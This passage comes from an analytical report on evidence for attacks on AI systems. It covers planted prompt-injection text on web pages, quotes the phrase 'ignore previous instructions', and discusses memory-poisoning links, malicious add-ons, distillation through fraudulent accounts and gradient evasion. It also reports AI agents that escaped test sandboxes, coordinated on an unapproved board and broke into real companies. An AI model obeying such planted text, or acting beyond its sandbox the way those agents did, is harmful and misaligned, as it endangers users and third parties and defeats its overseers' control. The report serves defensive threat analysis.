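The reporting duty may not cover some AI assistants. Ruohonen and Timmers read the law as excluding cloud computing, although the law's definition of a product includes remote processing that the product can't work without. An assistant built into a phone would probably be covered, but one available only through a website might not be. A theft through that assistant could then go unreported under this law, even if the provider had excellent evidence.

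### Incident lists that start from harm

Lists of AI incidents select events based on harm, whether or not an attacker was involved. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) separates AI incidents from AI hazards. In an incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, such as injury, property damage, a violation of rights or disruption of critical infrastructure. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database partly combines the two categories, because it accepts near-harm as well as harm. It also accepts allegations of either.

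These definitions suit people who want to learn from every kind of AI failure, but meeting them is poor evidence for a grade of Realized. If a patient follows a chatbot's bad medical advice and is injured, both lists count that as an incident even though no attacker was involved. A criminal's failed attempt to hijack an email assistant is at most a hazard or a near-harm.

### Five events under six rules

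The table shows how each rule applies to the invented email assistant, assuming that the flaw has a CVE identifier, the company has released an update, the EU law covers the product and CISA accepts the hidden paragraph as malicious code. Each event happens alone, and a credible source reports it publicly.

In the first event, a scan, a criminal searches for companies that run the vulnerable version. In the second, a researcher publishes a message that works. In the third, a criminal sends the message to a decoy inbox, and the assistant there obeys it. In the fourth, a filter stops the message before it reaches a real customer. In the last, the accountant's client loses money.

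| Rule | Scan | Published proof of concept | Honeypot hit | Blocked attempt | Successful theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEV | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SSVC | None | Public PoC | Active | Active | Active |
| CVSS 4 exploit maturity | Unreported | Proof-of-Concept | Attacked | Attacked | Attacked |
| Cyber Resilience Act duty | No | No | Probably not | No, but voluntary report possible | Yes |
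| OECD | Probably neither | Arguably a hazard | Arguably a hazard | Hazard | Incident |
| AI Incident Database | No | Probably not | Probably not | Probably, as near-harm | Yes |

Some of these answers are interpretations. CISA's examples of failed attempts don't mention a filter, for instance, but its list of reasons for failure is open-ended. The OECD's word "plausibly" requires a lot of judgment from the person applying it.

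The rules differ most on the honeypot hit and the blocked attempt. KEV, SSVC and CVSS treat both the same as the theft, because all three help defenders decide what to repair. For that purpose, a hit on a decoy is nearly as informative as a real theft, since it shows that somebody is sending out a working attack and the next target may be a real inbox. A mistake also does fairly little harm, because usually an agency just installs an update earlier than it needed to. In the terms used earlier, *F* is small compared with *M*.

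The EU duty gives a manufacturer 24 hours to report. A large email provider may block huge numbers of malicious messages, and if it had to report each newly targeted flaw that quickly, regulators could miss the breaches they most need to hear about. Requiring a breach keeps the reports fewer and more serious, but regulators may not hear of an attack until it has hurt someone.

The first three rules would be little help to an insurer estimating losses. A KEV entry shows that a vulnerability has been exploited, whether the evidence is one honeypot hit or a thousand thefts. The OECD's incidents would be more useful to the insurer once those that involved no attacker were removed.

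### The disputed ATLAS cases

Several ATLAS case studies that are hard to classify are clearer under these rules, though the rules give different results. The Amazon Q attack, in which a syntax error disabled the destructive code in an official release, would probably pass KEV's test for attempted exploitation. It wouldn't count as an actively exploited vulnerability under the recital to the EU law, because no user suffered a breach. But the law also requires manufacturers to report severe incidents, a separate category, and the recital's example is an attacker who gets malicious code into the channel for security updates. A manufacturer might therefore have to report the same event today, even though the code failed.

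If a tool such as ProKYC, which is designed to defeat identity checks, made a product flaw easier to exploit, CVSS would give that flaw its top value even before any customer had used the tool. CISA would wait for evidence that someone had tried to exploit the flaw.

KEV excludes security research and the EU recital excludes good-faith testing, so both would probably leave out the researchers' break-ins at Clearview AI and at exposed OpenClaw control panels. Neither exclusion supports MITRE's decision to call the Clearview AI break-in an incident and the OpenClaw one an exercise.

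## What evidence can show that an attack happened, and how much goes unseen?

All of these rules depend on somebody noticing an attack and reporting it. Their evidence can support one of four claims. In the email example, finding the hidden paragraph on a web page shows *presence*, because the text is where an assistant could read it. Proof that a criminal sent it to the accountant shows an *attempt*. If the assistant sent out the bank details, the attack was a *success*, and if the client lost money, it did *harm*. The rules differ partly in which of these claims they require.

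Most of the evidence comes from six kinds of source:

| Source | Strongest claim it usually supports | Who has an interest in the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' forensic records | Harm | Victims, who may want to hide a breach or claim for it on their insurance |
| AI providers' logs | Success | Providers, whose products failed |
| Honeypots | Attempt | Researchers and security firms, who need attacks to write about |
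| Malicious packages and models | Presence | Firms that sell scanners, and repositories that want to look safe |
| Web crawls | Presence | Researchers, and AI companies whose products read the web |
| Security companies' reports | Depends on the evidence behind them | Companies that sell protection |

### Victims' records and providers' logs

Forensic records are the files, messages and logs that investigators recover after a break-in. They are the best evidence of harm because they can connect an attack to a loss. To prove the theft from the accountant's client, an investigator would need the email, a record of what the assistant read, the web request it made and the bank's record of the transfer. With only the bank's record, the theft would look like ordinary fraud with a stolen password.

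The assistant's provider may have records of the middle of that chain. It may also be able to see the same hidden paragraph arriving in many inboxes, which no single victim could. But its logs end where the stolen data leaves its servers, so they can show that the attack succeeded but not what the criminal did next.

Outsiders rarely see either kind of record. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, and on Google's Gemini models. Readers see only the analysts' conclusions and have to trust them. Providers also have a reason to publicise the attacks they stopped and keep quiet about the others. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak. It was the company best placed to know, but it also had the most to lose. The statement may well be true, but nobody outside Microsoft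 can easily check it.

The law does little to make these records public. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but doesn't require the authorities to publish the reports. California's law for developers of the most advanced models doesn't require public disclosure either. An attack could therefore be reported properly and still never reach ATLAS.

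*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compares nine databases of AI incidents and flaws. Six of them, including MITRE's case studies, use media reports. Only one, an academic collection of 32 incidents, uses anonymous reports, which let a victim describe an attack without being named.

### Honeypots

A honeypot has no legitimate users, so anyone who contacts it is at least a little suspicious. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built one that imitates Ollama, a program that runs language models on the user's own computers and doesn't ask for a password by default. They ran four copies for 84 days, on a cloud service and a university network, and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses.

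Many of the nearly 300,000 interactions may not have been attacks on AI. About 79% were only requests for the server's list of models or software version, which legitimate scanning services also make. Many of the rest were trivial prompts, such as a request to multiply 7 by 8, probably sent to check that the model worked.

A small part of the traffic was much more serious. Some visitors tried to make the server mine cryptocurrency, and others used file paths that would have led to cloud credentials and private keys on a real machine. One set of instructions would have made a model ask its users for Bitcoin. These requests are good evidence of attempts, but they can't show that an attack succeeded because there was no model behind the decoy.

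A honeypot's design also determines which attacks it can record. Elzer and colleagues' honeypot trained no model, so nobody could poison its training data. They saw no indirect prompt injection, but the honeypot didn't read email or web pages, so that absence is almost no evidence about attacks on email assistants.

It's often unclear who sent the traffic. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 "attack sessions" on the security company's Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. According to SecurityWeek, a single campaign produced 80,469 of them in 11 days. GreyNoise believed that security researchers or bug hunters ran another campaign, though it couldn't rule out a less innocent explanation. CISA's rule excludes security research, so whether that campaign counts depends on a guess about motive.

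Careful attackers may avoid decoy systems, known as honeypots. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypot research, describes a study that found more than 21,000 open-source honeypots on the internet by looking for known signatures. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an AI attack agent that correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt included clues for spotting them, and 19% of the time without the clues. Honeypots therefore probably record a smaller share of skilled attacks than of crude, automated ones.

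### Malicious packages and models

Attackers also upload harmful software and models to public repositories, as with the Postmark email tool. This evidence is unusually easy to check, because anyone with a copy of the file can examine what it does. But the file alone doesn't show that anyone ran it. Download counts help, although automated systems download packages too. Researchers also upload test packages that look much like real attacks. Once a repository deletes a file, outsiders may have only a description from whoever found it.

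Inspection works much better on code than on the model itself. An analyst can find malware embedded in a model file, but a hidden trigger learned in training is spread across millions or billions of numbers, none of which looks malicious.

The data on how often such files cause breaches is poor. In HiddenLayer's (2026) survey of 250 IT and security leaders, malware in public model and code repositories was the most cited source of AI-related breaches, at 35%. That figure combines AI models with ordinary code. HiddenLayer also sells a product that checks models for malware, so it benefits from the finding.

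### Instructions planted on web pages

Web crawls can find injected text before anyone reports an attack. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly in an archive from October 2025, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Review identified 15,387 of the 31,206 matches as real instructions to an AI. The rest included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection.

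Even real instructions are often not attacks. Of the 15,387 instructions, about 4,100 told AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to reveal whether a visitor was a bot. The largest group was meant to disrupt the AI, often by asking it for random numbers. Site operators had placed 78% of the instructions on their own sites. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a model's system prompt. These were the closest to the email attack.

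Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions work by asking 13 models to summarise 100 of the pages, each in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or about 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models reading plain text. The test covered only summarising, and an agent that can send email or spend money might behave differently.

The search also missed attacks because it couldn't detect unfamiliar wording. The EchoLeak email, which Aim Security worded as an ordinary request to a human reader, would probably have matched none of the 3,963 phrases. The search could also miss instructions in other languages, and a site can show the instruction only to AI visitors and show the crawler a page without it.

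Google ran a similar search in April 2026 and also found that most matches were harmless text about prompt injection. The few attempts at data theft were simple, and one appeared to be a website author's experiment. Google found a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't publish the underlying counts, so the rise could represent thousands of pages or a handful.

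### Security companies' reports and surveys

A security company can see attacks on its customers that nobody else sees, but it also profits when people worry about them. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, reports that indirect prompt injection is "no longer merely theoretical but is being actively weaponized". Its main example is a scam page selling "military glasses", with hidden text instructing any AI system that reviews advertisements to approve the page.

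This is much better evidence than a prank on a personal website, because whoever planted the text was apparently trying to make money from a fraud. It shows presence and very probably an attempt, but not success. Unit 42 writes that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed ad-checking system. It also has little information about which attacks work, so it grades severity by what the attacker wanted, and an attack it rates "critical" may have had no effect.

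Surveys reach victims who never publish anything, but the results are hard to interpret. In HiddenLayer's 2025 survey, 74% of organisations said they definitely knew they had had an AI breach in 2024. In its 2026 survey, 31% said they didn't know whether they had had one in the past 12 months, so at most 69% could have been sure of a breach. Either breaches became less common, organisations became less certain, or the surveys differed in their questions or respondents. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report*, which the security vendor Netskope distributes, 39% of respondents reported an AI near-miss and 10% didn't know.

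None of these percentages can support a grade for a technique, because the respondents didn't identify an event that anyone could check. They are more useful as evidence of under-reporting. In the 2026 HiddenLayer survey, 53% of respondents admitted withholding reports of breaches because they feared a backlash. People have little reason to invent that about themselves, although HiddenLayer sells monitoring tools and gains from the finding.

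### Why attacks on AI are hard to see

Antivirus software can recognise a known malicious file by a fingerprint calculated from its contents. Injected text has no stable fingerprint, since an attacker can word the same instruction in countless ways. It also looks like ordinary text, so "Please send the March invoices to this address" is a normal request from a manager but an attack from a stranger.

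Poisoned data is also hard to recognize as an attack because it looks like ordinary bad data. If a spam filter starts letting through messages from one sender, an attacker may have fed it false labels, or careless users may have clicked the wrong button. Investigators might not notice until months later, after the filter has learned from millions of other messages. Models also make mistakes without any attacker, so a company may treat a successful attack as a malfunction and simply fix the error.

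Logs often can't show whether an attack happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies running AI systems may be unable to monitor the material users give a model. AI agents' memory systems may also be too hard to trace. Keeping more logs would help investigators but would mean storing more of people's private conversations. The evidence may also be divided among a cloud provider, a model developer and the company that built the application, so none of them sees the whole attack.

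Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. These were service incidents in general, which nobody was necessarily trying to hide. Monitors would probably do worse against an attacker who was trying to avoid detection.

Incident counts therefore don't reliably show how the threat is changing. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a count can rise because people report more, because more people use AI, or because each use has become more dangerous. Readers can also mistake missing data for an absence of harm. The AI Incident Database has optional fields for details such as the attacker's intent, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill them in inconsistently, which makes it hard even to separate attacks from accidents.

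### Attacks found years later

A study of conventional software provides a rare measurement of attacks that the public record missed. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitraș (2013) searched for zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before its public disclosure, in records that the antivirus company Symantec had collected from 11 million computers. Their study covered 2008 to 2011.

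The researchers started with flaws that were already public and identified the malware that exploited each one. They took the fingerprints of the malicious files from Symantec's antivirus detections, then searched for them in older records of everything that participating customers had downloaded, including files nobody had suspected at the time. If a file appeared in those records before the flaw it exploited was disclosed, they had found a zero-day attack.

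The search found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which were not previously known to have been used this way. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. Dumitraș's *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* reports a median of eight months and describes all the durations as minimums, because the first recorded download may not have been the first attack. Fifteen of the 18 flaws were used against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, and Dumitraș notes that such rare attacks are unlikely to appear in honeypots.

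The automated search missed most of the 43 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had listed from the same years. The 11 new ones it found bring the total to at least 54. The search also started from disclosed flaws, so it couldn't find attacks on flaws that were still secret.

This study would be difficult to repeat for prompt injection. It worked because Symantec had kept records of harmless-looking files and because identical files always have the same fingerprint. An email provider that had kept old messages and was allowed to search them could look for a known injection, but it would miss every reworded version. The original search was already poor at detecting attacks through web pages, malware that changes its form, and malicious files that aren't programs, which are the cases most like prompt injection.

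Khodayari and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by checking the Internet Archive for older copies of the pages they studied. Of the 8,620 pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection, so those injections had been public for a year before the researchers counted them.

### What a missing report proves

How much should a defender conclude when nobody has reported the use of a technique? Let *u* be the probability that a threat actor has used it, judged before looking for reports. Let *d* be the probability that, if someone has used it, somebody detects this and publishes it. Assuming there are no false reports, the probability that someone has used the technique although no report exists is

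*u*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ud*).

The numerator is the probability that the technique was used but not reported, and the denominator is the probability that there is no report, whether or not the technique was used.

If attackers have used 300 of 1,000 techniques (*u* = 0.3) and *d* = 0.9, reports exist for 270 of those 300. Attackers have used 30 of the 730 techniques without a report, or about 4%. The lack of a report is then strong evidence that attackers have not used a technique, since it lowers the probability of use from 30% to about 4%. If *d* = 0.1, reports exist for only 30 techniques, and attackers have used 270 of the other 970, or about 28%. The lack of a report is then very weak evidence, since it lowers the probability only from 30% to about 28%.

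The zero-day study suggests a value between these two. The public already knew about 7 of the 18 flaws the study found, which would make *d* about 0.39 and the probability of unreported use about 21%. These estimates are rough because the 18 flaws were not a random sample and attacks on AI may well be harder to see.

These differences can change a decision. The hospital described earlier wanted to treat a technique as realized if the probability of use was above 10%. It should do so when *d* is 0.1, even though nobody has reported an attack, but not when *d* is 0.9. The insurer, whose threshold was 50%, would wait in both cases.

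The value of *d* varies between the techniques in a catalogue. It is probably fairly high for malicious packages, which stay in public view until somebody examines them. It is probably very low for attacks that work out whether a person's record was in a model's training data, because the attacker only needs to send queries that look normal. That attack's Feasible grade in ATLAS is therefore very weak evidence that nobody has used it.

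*d* also depends on how often attackers use the technique. If each use independently has a 5% chance of leading to a published report, the chance of at least one report is 5% after one use, 40% after ten and more than 99% after a hundred. A lack of reports is then good evidence against widespread use but poor evidence against a few targeted attacks. But the chances may not be independent. If no assistant keeps a record of what it reads, every theft will be hard to detect for the same reason.

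## Which attacks on AI systems have been recorded in the wild?

Criminals have stolen email through a malicious add-on for AI agents, and a man wearing a wig collected millions of dollars by getting past an automated identity check. For most other types of attack, public reports show only that someone tried. Some of the types researchers have studied most have no confirmed cases.

### Web pages that address AI readers

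An attacker can hide instructions on a web page and wait for an AI assistant to read them. Google, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 and the security firm Forcepoint have each searched for such pages and found some.

The military-glasses scam that Unit 42 reported is still one of the clearest cases. Hidden text on the page was written to look like a change to the system instructions. It included a claim that a compliance team had already checked the advertisement, and it repeated the word "APPROVED". Unit 42 also found text promoting a phishing site that copied a well-known betting platform, and pages designed to make an agent send money. It described earlier finds as mostly milder, such as "hire me" prompts that job applicants hid in their résumés.

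Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two more campaigns with criminal aims, which the security company Zscaler documented. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers raised their pages' search rankings so that agents were more likely to find them, which suggests that the campaigns were not pranks.

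Forcepoint's evidence is more mixed. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani presents ten pages as confirmation that attackers have "weaponized" the technique. One page contains a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and step-by-step payment instructions. Another instructs any AI with command-line access to delete a directory. But a page with a prompt for a secret key also includes an instruction not to "spit out the flag". Players hunt for flags in hacking contests, so that page may be a puzzle. Other pages contain prompts for a poem about corn or the word "cows", and one has hidden text labeled "AI funnies". Sewani writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but documents only the text on the pages, not a payment, deletion or leak.

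Page counts can also overstate how many people are involved. One of Sewani's pages contains an instruction for the AI to send its user to the site's own address and then "Stop here". Khodayari and colleagues found a template with nearly the same wording 1,262 times, all on a single host. In the web archive that supplied most of their data, only 285 of 24.8 million hosts carried planted instructions, about one in 87,000. The true share is higher because their search covered only known phrases.

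Their tests give a rough idea of how often such text works. Closed commercial models followed the planted instruction in 0.6% of runs and small open models in 4.2%. When the researchers supplied the whole server response instead of plain text, models followed the instruction in only 0.2% of runs. However, about a quarter of those runs produced no usable answer, mostly because the input was too long, so the low rate is partly due to failed runs rather than resistance to the attack. In six runs, a model's output identified the planted instruction, but the model followed it anyway.

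Google found sites with commands to delete every file on the reader's machine, but judged the commands unlikely to succeed. It saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers were not yet using this research at scale. It expects that to change, because agents can now do more and automation is making attacks cheaper.

This evidence should be enough to move indirect prompt injection from Demonstrated, its ATLAS grade in July 2026, to Realized. That grade requires that a threat actor has used the technique, not that it succeeded, and the advertising scam and the two Zscaler campaigns very probably qualify. They don't show that an agent obeyed the injected instructions, which would take a log from a provider or victim of an assistant reading one of these pages and then making the payment. The hypothetical theft from the accountant's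 client needs even stronger evidence, because these pages were open to any visitor, while the email attack targets one person's private data.

### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

Many assistants save facts about their users and apply them in later conversations. If an outsider adds a false fact, it may influence answers for months. Researchers call this memory poisoning, and the best field evidence for it involves ordinary businesses.

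Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. It found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, intended to plant a favourable memory of the company in the user's assistant. The companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page or sent a similar link by email. Clicking it opened the assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies worked in health, finance, law and other fields, and one sold security products.

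The attempts are well documented, since anyone can read the instruction in the link. Their effect is much less clear. Microsoft did not say how many people clicked the links, and its example of a finance chief who signs a bad contract is invented. It reported that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its own Copilot. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also puts the number of companies at over 50, which is higher than the original figure.

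It's also debatable whether these companies are threat actors. Microsoft called them "Legitimate businesses, not threat actors", yet it listed their conduct under two ATLAS techniques and advised security teams to hunt for it. Microsoft traced many of the buttons to free tools such as CiteMET. CiteMET's maker told de Wet that the word "remember" was never meant to be coercive (*Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*, 2026).

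The user's consent is a better test of whether something counts as an attack than the company's reputation. Someone who clicks a button marked "Summarize" has agreed to a summary, not to a lasting change in what their assistant recommends. The companies used the technique without permission, so by this test memory poisoning has been attempted in the wild. A hospital deciding whether to let staff use assistants with memory should count these cases, though a police force counting crimes probably shouldn't.

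### Malicious models and agent add-ons

This family has the strongest evidence of success. The copied Postmark tool sent users' emails to its author, and the infected models on Hugging Face gave an attacker control of any computer that loaded them.

The evidence of the attack's scale is weaker, because download counts don't show how many people used the Postmark copy, how many of them had confidential mail stolen, or whether the attacker read it.

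These attacks succeeded through ordinary malicious code. The developer of the Postmark copy persuaded people to install a program and then changed it, which didn't require fooling a model. In the infected model files, the harmful part was a program packaged with the model. Neither case is evidence that a threat actor has trained a hidden trigger into a model. Attackers have also used conventional means to break into the servers on which companies run AI, as in the ShadowRay campaign.

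Defenders can act on this without waiting for better evidence. Checking who publishes an add-on and reviewing each update before installing it would help against the Postmark attack, whether or not the defender considers it an attack on AI.

### Distillation through false accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Companies routinely do it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, including over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek.

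That is an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could reach. Anthropic detected the campaigns by comparing accounts, which revealed a pattern no outsider could have seen. Variations of the same narrow request arrived tens of thousands of times, and accounts shared payment methods and timing. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests.

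Anthropic gave fairly detailed evidence of who was responsible. It traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress and reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. In some cases, other companies had observed the same actors.

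Readers still have to take most of this on trust. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it used the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. The Next Web reported that three US security agencies made a similar accusation in September 2026 against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. That makes Anthropic's central claim more credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on what American AI companies told them.

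The campaigns succeeded in getting answers from Claude, but it is unclear how much those answers improved the Chinese models. Anthropic wrote that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but published no measurement. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

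It is debatable whether the distillation was an attack. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method and bases its complaint on breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) asked where "industry standard practice" begins, and Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

A breach of a provider's terms is, by itself, a poor test of whether an attack occurred. Providers can forbid almost anything, including uses that harm nobody, so if a catalogue counted every breach as an attack, they could change what counts as an attack by rewriting their terms. A student who pays for a chatbot under their own name, saves a few hundred answers and trains a small model on them for a class may have broken a contract, but few security teams would call that an intrusion.

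The false accounts are much better grounds for calling the campaigns attacks. Anthropic didn't sell access to Claude in China, and it banned accounts that it caught. According to Anthropic, the operators got around both controls by using false identities and replacing each banned account with a new one. That would be access without the owner's permission, whatever the terms said about training. Classifying the campaigns by how the companies got in is also more practical, because a provider can verify identities more easily than it can find out what a customer does with the answers.

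### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Evasion means altering an input so that a model misreads it, for example changing a phishing page so that a detector passes it as harmless. Thousands of papers study how to do this mathematically. Let *s*(*x*) be the detector's phishing score for a page whose pixels have the brightness values *x*. The gradient, written ∇*s*(*x*), gives the rate at which the score rises as each pixel gets brighter. An attacker who knows the gradient can move every pixel a small distance *ε* in the direction that lowers the score:

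*x*′ = *x* − *ε* · sign(∇*s*(*x*)).

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the detector's score changes at a rate of 0.001 per unit of brightness for each pixel. Shifting every pixel by 0.05 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by about 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.5. A person might barely notice the difference, but it could change the detector's output. The attacker needs the model itself, or a stand-in that behaves like it, to do this.

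Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* that criminals use simpler methods. They searched the AI Incident Database, which had more than 1,600 reports at the time, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then asked a security company for data from its commercial phishing detector, which compares images of web pages with those of known brands.

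In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted sites, and sent them to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about half, stopping once they had found 100 that might have been deliberate attempts at evasion. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Some pages left out the logo. Phishers have used such tricks against text-reading software for decades.

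Two other parts of the study help explain why attackers might not use gradients. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past seven detectors, four teams succeeded with all ten pages. One of these teams was a single person, who finished in 12 days by relying on knowledge of web pages. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past several layers of defence, many of which check the account's behaviour rather than its posts. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, so optimizing an image against one model may achieve nothing.

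The phishing sample is limited, however, because it contained only pages about which the detector was uncertain. If an attacker lowered a page's score just past the threshold, analysts might still have reviewed it. If the attacker pushed the score much lower, the detector would have confidently classified the page as harmless and no analyst would have seen it. This method was therefore most likely to miss the best gradient attacks. The data also came from only one company and one month.

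The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its text. The researchers wrote that they couldn't be certain how the 100 pages were made, since a blurred logo could come from a calculation or a guess. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answered their own question with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Later work hasn't produced a clear counterexample. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviewed the evasion cases in ATLAS and counted one incident as real adversarial evasion, but described it as "more of a brute-force attack". *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) found that some supposedly real-world cases were academic tests, a few of them on live products, in which it was unclear what a criminal would have gained. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) repeated that there was no concrete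 evidence of an attacker using gradients to get past network intrusion detection, but it cited Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds little independent support.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports research in which the technique evaded a malware detector in commercial use by changing a few bytes of a file. It also notes that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best, though this would take more attempts. An investigator who recovered the altered file might be unable to tell which method had produced it.

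The evidence, including the wig at ID.me and the hand-altered logos in ATLAS, strongly supports the claim that real attackers often succeed by simple means, but it doesn't support the claim that nobody computes gradients. The economic argument may also weaken with time. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who said the expensive part is building a tool that can produce many varied attacks, not calculating the change. AI has made that kind of engineering cheaper since 2022.

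For a defender, how an attack works matters less than whether it succeeds. If a bank's phishing detector misses a page with a blurred logo, attackers can exploit the flaw without any mathematics. It makes sense to fix that urgent problem first, even if a few attackers are using gradient-based methods undetected.

### Poisoned and recovered training data

Poisoning means altering the data a model learns from. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which poisoning was the leading concern. The same year, the consultancy Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would use training-data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. The few results in the incident database that August gave no sign of attacks on that scale.

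Microsoft's chatbot Tay is still the clearest public example of successful poisoning, since everyone could see the abuse its users had taught it. Tay shows that poisoning can work on a product that learns directly from conversations with the public, but it is weak evidence about today's large models, whose developers usually collect data in advance, filter it and train for months.

Planted web text could eventually provide a case. Khodayari and colleagues searched a web archive that developers commonly use to train language models, and about 1,500 of the instructions they found were meant to improve somebody's reputation. On one site, 540 pages carried the same template instructing AI systems to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and to trust no other. If a developer trained on those pages, the text might influence the model. To demonstrate that it had, somebody would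 have to show that the text reached the training data, survived filtering and changed the model's answers, and that its author intended that result. An outsider would find all but the first of these hard to show.

An attacker can recover training data from a finished model by querying it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2020 that OpenAI's GPT-2 would reproduce memorised passages from its training data, including people's contact details. There is still no well-documented case of a criminal doing this for gain.

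One explanation is that a thief who wants patient records can usually get more of them, and better organized, by stealing a password to the hospital's database. The other is that thefts of records from models go unnoticed. The distillation campaigns make this more plausible, because they were discovered partly through their millions of requests, and recovering one person's record might take far fewer. A hospital that trains a model on patient records should therefore rely on its own tests of what the model reveals.

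### AI agents that broke out of tests

Several times in 2026, AI agents attacked real companies during tests that were supposed to be isolated. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

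Anthropic disclosed four incidents between late July and early September in which Claude models entered outside systems. Its September assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

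These were attacks by AI, mostly on ordinary computers, so they don't belong in a count of attacks on AI systems. They matter here because they don't fit either of the two types of case study in ATLAS. Each began as an exercise with the tester's permission but ended in a system whose owner had given none, which makes it an incident for that owner. Classifying these cases by how they began would mean recording a break-in at a real company as a demonstration.

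These attacks are also hard to fit to the definition of a threat actor as a person or group. No employee of OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have chosen the targets, and the agents were neither criminals nor researchers. The attacks were clearly real under a rule based on permission, because the systems' owners hadn't agreed to them. It is unclear whether they count under a rule based on malice, such as the EU's requirement of a "malicious actor", since METR's account suggests the agents were seeking information about a test.

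Few criminal cases are as well documented as these incidents, because the developers had records of what the agents did and METR's account came from outside the company responsible. Without those records, outsiders could easily have misjudged the events. In one of the Anthropic incidents, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Someone who found it without knowing its origin would probably have blamed a criminal and counted it as another attack in the wild.

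### The record in December 2026

The table uses the stages of evidence described earlier: presence, attempt, success and harm. Its last column shows the level of confidence that a threat actor has used the technique against a real target, whether or not it worked.

| Family | Strongest evidence | Furthest stage shown in the wild | Confidence in use, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions on web pages | Advertising scam found by Unit 42; two campaigns found by Zscaler | Attempt | High |
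| Memory poisoning | 50 prompts from 31 companies, found by Microsoft | Attempt | High if businesses acting without users' consent count, otherwise low |
| Malicious models and agent add-ons | Copied Postmark tool | Success | Very high |
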